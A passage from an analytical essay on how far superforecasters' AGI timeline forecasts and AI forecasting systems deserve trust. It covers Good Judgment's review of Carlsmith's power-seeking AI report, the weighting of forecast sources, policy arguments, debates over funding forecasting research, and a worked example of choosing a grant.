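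FutureSearch tracks forecasters it thinks have the best records, though none of their AGI forecasts has resolved. They mostly pushed their dates later during 2025, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch links these shifts to which companies' models were in the news. The forecasters may all have learned the same thing, or they may be overreacting to the latest model. Superforecasters are unusually good at avoiding overreaction, though they reacted too little on the MATH benchmark.

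A reader can guard against mistaking luck for skill by setting a rule for choosing forecasters before looking at anyone's AGI date. For example, the reader could take everyone who finished in the top tenth of last year's AI forecasting survey and see how they do this year. If they stay near the top, their AGI dates deserve more attention. People who know a lot about AI don't always predict that AGI will arrive soon. Ege Erdil, who is on FutureSearch's list, has argued that it is decades away.

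### AI forecasting systems as a test of the argument

AI systems can now compete with good human forecasters on politics, which makes it possible to test the claim that a geopolitical record earns trust on AGI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, but had dropped to 40th partway through the summer contest. Alexander thinks the best systems and the best people are now too close to tell apart, though he extrapolated from Metaculus's scores that its professional forecasters were still about six months ahead.

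Good Judgment disagrees that AI systems have caught up. It objects to the old human scores on ForecastBench and argues that many of the benchmark's questions about real-world events concern standard data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, rather than the messier problems its clients bring. It also suspects that the systems copy prediction-market prices. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed GPT-4.5 these prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

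Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market was at 92%, its squared error was only 0.08² = 0.0064, so that meeting is very weak evidence that superforecasters are more accurate. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence if an outsider confirmed it.

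Suppose that next year an AI system matches superforecasters on political questions, and that it gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance while they still give it 10%. If a geopolitical record is enough to justify trusting a forecaster about AGI, both forecasts deserve equal trust. Anyone reluctant to trust the system needs a reason that doesn't count just as much against superforecasters.

Several obvious reasons fail this test because they apply equally to the AI system and to superforecasters. The system's record would consist of short-term questions, as superforecasters' records do. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that Metaculus's comparisons of AI systems with people are mostly about geopolitics, as were the tournaments that produced superforecasters. Nobody has scored either the system or superforecasters on AGI dates.

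A better reason is that the system may be copying. If it is accurate because it uses market prices, its AGI date may be little more than a summary of forecasts that Clara can read online herself. But this reason is about how the system gets its answers, so if Clara relies on it, she is no longer judging by the track record alone. She then has to ask how superforecasters get their answers too, and their lower noise and knowledge of politics are little help in choosing between panels' AGI dates.

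AI systems might one day provide better evidence than people can. If researchers trained a capable model only on text from before 2010, they could score its 15-year forecasts immediately, as long as no later information had leaked into the training data. They can't test people this way, because people already know what happened in those 15 years.

Alexander's own reaction shows how easily people make exceptions. He used two systems to forecast whether the United States and China would sign a treaty slowing AI development, enforced by technical checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put much of its money and effort into achieving such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at. He admits that it looks bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflict with his view of the world. A treaty between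 two governments is much more like a tournament question than AGI is, so anyone who rejects the systems' treaty forecasts has even less reason to accept their AGI dates. Clara would do better to write down which questions she will trust a forecaster on before she sees the answers.

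## How funders and policymakers have used the forecasts

Funders have paid superforecasters for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and advisers have included such forecasts in their reviews, but no public account links a specific grant, law or regulation to any of these forecasts. Forecasting organisations say they have more influence in private, but outsiders can't check this.

### The review that Open Philanthropy paid for

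The best-documented case is Good Judgment's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022. When the exchange collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), took over the funding. It recommended a $231,000 contract that also covered forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

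Good Judgment divided the first 21 reviewers into 10 superforecasters with expertise in AI and 11 without it. The median probability that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 was 75% among those with expertise and 60% among those without. This difference is consistent with the idea that ignorance of AI makes superforecasters' dates too late. But it could easily be chance, because both groups were small and their answers ranged from 9% to 91.5% among those with expertise and from 5% to 90% among those without.

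Carlsmith's report splits the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. The table compares his probabilities with the superforecasters' final medians, which he reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
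| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises are true | 5% | 1% |

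The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the rest. Deferring to them on timing would have moved him towards expecting advanced AI sooner. People who cite this review as a reason to relax about AI are therefore relying on the superforecasters' possibly correct judgment of what happens after such systems exist, rather than on a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

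Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the overall risk only "somewhat". The reviewers' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He also considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, which gave him another reason not to defer on it.

He had also expected many thoughtful people to see less risk than he did. Suppose he began at 5% and thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than him. If a higher answer from them would have moved him to 8%, then a lower answer should move him to x, where

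0.8x + 0.2 × 8% = 5%

so x is 4.25%. (The 80% and the 8% are invented.) A small change can therefore be the right response to a large disagreement, if one saw the disagreement coming. But this works only for someone who really did expect it, and Carlsmith acknowledges that he didn't write down a forecast beforehand.

Carlsmith also suggests that superforecasters' written reasons may be a poor guide to the quality of their forecasts. Superforecasters and those who disagree with them may know the same considerations and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Good forecasters' biggest advantage may be in that weighing, which a written review may not show. If so, unimpressive reviews are weaker evidence against the forecasts than they seem.

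The project influenced at least one analyst's opinion. Open Philanthropy's account of the contract includes the review's publication in October 2023 but no later grant or change of strategy.

### Advisers who combine several sources

Organisations that advise others on AI rarely rely on superforecasters alone. In its review of AI timelines, Epoch AI put explicit weights on its sources, giving Metaculus 0.23 and Samotsvety more. Neither is a panel of superforecasters in the narrow sense. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival, so the weights have to rest on judgment. Because the weights are explicit, a reader who disagrees can change them and see how the result changes.

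Superforecasters' forecasts can also be used as inputs to other people's models. Epoch AI's "direct approach" model estimates when transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's) will arrive, using assumptions about spending and how quickly algorithms improve. Hadshar ran the model with three sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Median year | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 70% |
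| XPT experts | 2052 | 49% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 38% |

Most of the inputs behind this 29-year gap are about the near future. The XPT superforecasters' answers imply that better algorithms will make training roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI assumes 1.6 to 4.5 times. Anyone who uses the 2065 date also relies on the superforecasters' forecast of training costs, which was too low almost from the start. With a model, users can at least see the bad input and replace it while keeping the rest, which they can't do with a date alone.

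80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, took a less formal approach in its 2025 review of AGI forecasts. It covered five groups: leaders of AI companies, AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters, the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety. From the XPT it took the superforecasters' 25% chance of "advanced AI" by 2048, and gave several reasons not to rely on it:

- the forecasts came before ChatGPT, which led many people to expect AGI sooner;
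- the superforecasters lacked expertise in AI;
- events had already disproved their predictions about the growth of computing power used in training;
- organisers had selected them for forecasting current events, a skill that might not extend to a new technology decades away.

The review also criticized the other groups. Company leaders know the most about the next generation of models but need to raise money. AI researchers had underestimated progress and gave inconsistent answers, predicting a much later date for automating all occupations than for all tasks. Metaculus and Samotsvety attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

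The review gave every group some weight and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, although many experts expected it much later. The XPT superforecasters probably made little difference to this conclusion. The other four groups still gave a wide range of dates without them, and the review favored studying the causes of AI progress directly.

The review also compares the situation to boarding a plane that 30% of experts say will explode. A passenger should stay off whether the right figure is 10% or 50%. This is a good argument for taking precautions against early AGI when the burden is small compared with the harm. It doesn't help someone choose between two expensive plans that suit different dates.

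### Governments

In *Comment on “Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it”* (2026), Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, says the institute has advised senior national security officials in the United States and informed research at American and British agencies. He says it is also in touch with the US Congressional Budget Office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that its work is cited prominently in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports by the research organisation RAND.

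None of this shows that a government has acted on an AGI date. The institute also studies biological risk, economic effects and AI systems' own forecasting ability, so an official who cites its work may be interested in one of those subjects instead. Rosenberg's most specific example from national security concerns AI forecasting ability. Senior officials took notice when the institute's ForecastBench results suggested that AI systems might catch up with the best human forecasters within about a year. Rosenberg can't give details of what they did next.

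The institute has also worked with AI companies on their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they need as their models become more capable. One reader objected that superforecasters wrongly consider extinction unlikely, so their advice may have made those policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. If he is right, the companies could use the work without choosing between the two groups or adopting superforecasters' AGI dates.

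Governments do use forecasters for other purposes. The UK government's internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, covers geopolitics. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, spoke at an environment ministry briefing in November 2024 about how superforecasting supports the UK's Biological Security Strategy, according to a Good Judgment text copied by Longterm Wiki. These uses are much closer to the original tournaments, so they aren't evidence of whether superforecasters can predict when AGI will arrive.

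### Whether a law can rest on a forecaster's number

Private funders can back whatever forecast they find convincing, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability therefore have to explain it to the public, which they can't do if the forecaster has given them a track record but no explanation.

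Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The ban would harm the companies and researchers who benefit from these models, and a panel's percentage estimate of the risk would give them no reasoning to examine or dispute.

The argument is about the probability of extinction, but it also applies to AGI dates when a government uses them to justify coercion. Suppose a government limits the size of training runs because forecasters expect AGI by 2030. A start-up that has to cancel its product can reasonably ask why they expect that. The case for demanding an explanation is weaker for a worker-retraining scheme, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't restrict anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can help with such lower-stakes policies. They also think past skill at predicting these milestones is evidence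 of future skill, so they would presumably take a good record on AI benchmarks more seriously than one on elections.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty counts against delaying regulation as well as imposing it. Officials who postpone regulation because superforecasters expect AGI in 2047 are also acting on a number they may not be able to explain. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat delaying and imposing regulation differently, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't make a late date more likely to be right, and people whom an unregulated technology might harm are also owed an explanation.

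*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* makes the best case for giving policymakers numbers. Karger points out that people in policy debates already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. A hearing on AI risk, for example, assumes that the risk is big enough to discuss. Published probabilities give people a starting point, so that someone can say they are much more worried than the experts, or that the superforecasters have missed something important. Karger compares this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has recorded economists' expectations about growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

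The comparison with economic forecasting is a good argument for recording AGI forecasts regularly, as LEAP does, and for publishing superforecasters' dates. It is a weaker argument for deferring to those dates. New growth and unemployment figures come out every few months, so anyone can check whose economic expectations to trust, but nobody can do that for AGI dates yet.

Karger also concedes that it is very hard for a policymaker to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain what is going on. Officials do use a retail sales index he helps produce at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, because they can see how a model builds it from data. He thinks there is less evidence so far that forecasts based on individual judgment are useful to decision-makers.

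The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to officials using the number itself as the reason for a policy. They don't want forecasters to stop publishing, and they praise the XPT for including its participants' reasons. Publishing the reasons helps address their objection, but officials who rely on reasons that they and the public have checked are no longer deferring to the forecasters.

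Officials who accept the numbers can also misread them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only for an estimate around a thousandth as high. Officials could just as easily misread the LEAP superforecasters' conditional date of 2047.

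### Whether forecasting research earns its funding

In 2026 the lack of visible decisions based on forecasts became an argument for ending their funding. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), the forecaster Marcus Abramovitch proposed that effective altruists, who try to direct charity to where it does the most good, stop paying for forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the betting site Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people valued forecasting more. He estimates that funders in the movement have spent nearly $100 million on it. For other causes they can point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria, but he thinks forecasting has produced nothing comparable.

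He argues that forecasting became part of the movement's culture because it is fun and feels productive. He accepts that it made sense to try something with a small chance of a huge benefit, but says funders who reason this way have to stop paying for it when the benefit doesn't appear.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had already announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The notice, dated 25 February 2026 and posted on its *Request for Proposals* for projects that use AI to improve forecasting, adds that it expects to support fewer of these projects than it first announced. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI, so this was partly a reorganisation. Forecasting projects may now have to compete with other AI work for grants, which would test their value more rigorously.

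Rosenberg concedes that forecasting research has had far less effect than he had hoped, but he compares it with the work of think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. Many of his examples are confidential. Abramovitch replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the evidence.

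One of Rosenberg's examples is partly public. He says the XPT helped inspire Coefficient Giving to request proposals for better AI benchmarks, and that the request cites the tournament. XPT participants had forecast that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and their forecasts showed that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's effects. The tournament's influence on this funder didn't depend on the superforecasters' AGI dates. Their underestimates of AI progress didn't weaken the case for the request either, because faster progress made new benchmarks more urgent.

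Rosenberg also argues that philanthropists and governments spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so even slightly better decisions could pay for the research. If forecasting cost $10 million a year and influenced the use of $1 billion, it would break even by making that spending 1% more valuable. Abramovitch distrusts this kind of calculation because people are bad at estimating small percentages. He is right that nobody has measured the 1%, but the same objection would apply to most policy research.

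Rosenberg, who heads the institute behind both large superforecaster panels, defends the field but doesn't treat superforecasters as authorities on AI. He has been "underwhelmed" by how well both they and typical experts predict AI capabilities, and thinks funders still need better guidance on whom to believe. He says the institute's research would be much more helpful if it identified experts whom people should trust, and the institute is now using LEAP to look for "top AI forecasters".

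### A grant that pays off only after 2035

Suppose Clara runs a small foundation and has $1 million to give. One option is a scheme that prepares teenagers for careers in AI safety research, starting in 2036. She values it at $3 million if AGI comes after 2035 and at nothing if AGI comes sooner, because the students would be too late. The other option is to support researchers who are already working, which she values at $2 million whenever AGI arrives. If p is the probability of AGI by the end of 2035, the expected value of the training scheme is

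(1 − p) × $3 million

This is more than $2 million when p is below one third.

The table shows which option each forecast favours. The figures for the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety come from a straight line between their 2030 and 2050 forecasts, as Hadshar reports them. Clara reaches 25% by giving half the weight to the 10% invented for the superforecasters.

| Forecast | AGI by 2035 | Value of the training scheme | Better grant |
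|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 6% | $2.82 million | Training scheme |
| Clara, giving superforecasters half the weight | 25% | $2.25 million | Training scheme |
| Samotsvety | 39% | $1.83 million | Current researchers |
| Clara on her own | 50% | $1.50 million | Current researchers |

With log-odds averaging, Clara should switch to the training scheme if she gives superforecasters more than about 0.32 of the weight. She therefore needs to know whether they deserve 0.2 or 0.5, but she can leave open whether they deserve 0.5 or 0.8, because both lead to the same grant.

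The disagreement would matter less if the other option were clearly better or worse. The training scheme would be the better choice under all four forecasts if Clara valued the current researchers' work at $1.4 million, and under none of them if she valued it at $2.9 million. She should work out the break-even probability before spending weeks deciding whom to trust, since she may find that every plausible forecast is on the same side of it.

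Clara should also check whether early AGI would make the scheme worthless. Suppose some students would be useful before they finished, so that the scheme was still worth $1 million if AGI came by 2035. Its expected value would then be $3 million minus p × $2 million. It would now be worth funding on Samotsvety's forecast too, at $2.22 million, and on her own forecast she would be indifferent. She could also pay for the first two years and then decide again, which would limit her loss if the evidence for early AGI became stronger.

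The choice of forecast matters much more for a grant that pays off only if AGI comes by 2035, such as an emergency plan for the next few years, than for one that pays off only if AGI comes later, such as a training scheme. Samotsvety puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 39% and the XPT superforecasters put it at 6%, so a funder who followed Samotsvety would value the emergency plan 6.5 times as highly as one who followed the superforecasters. The training scheme's value would differ by a factor of only about 1.5, because the superforecasters put the chance of AGI after 2035 at 94% and Samotsvety puts it at 61%.
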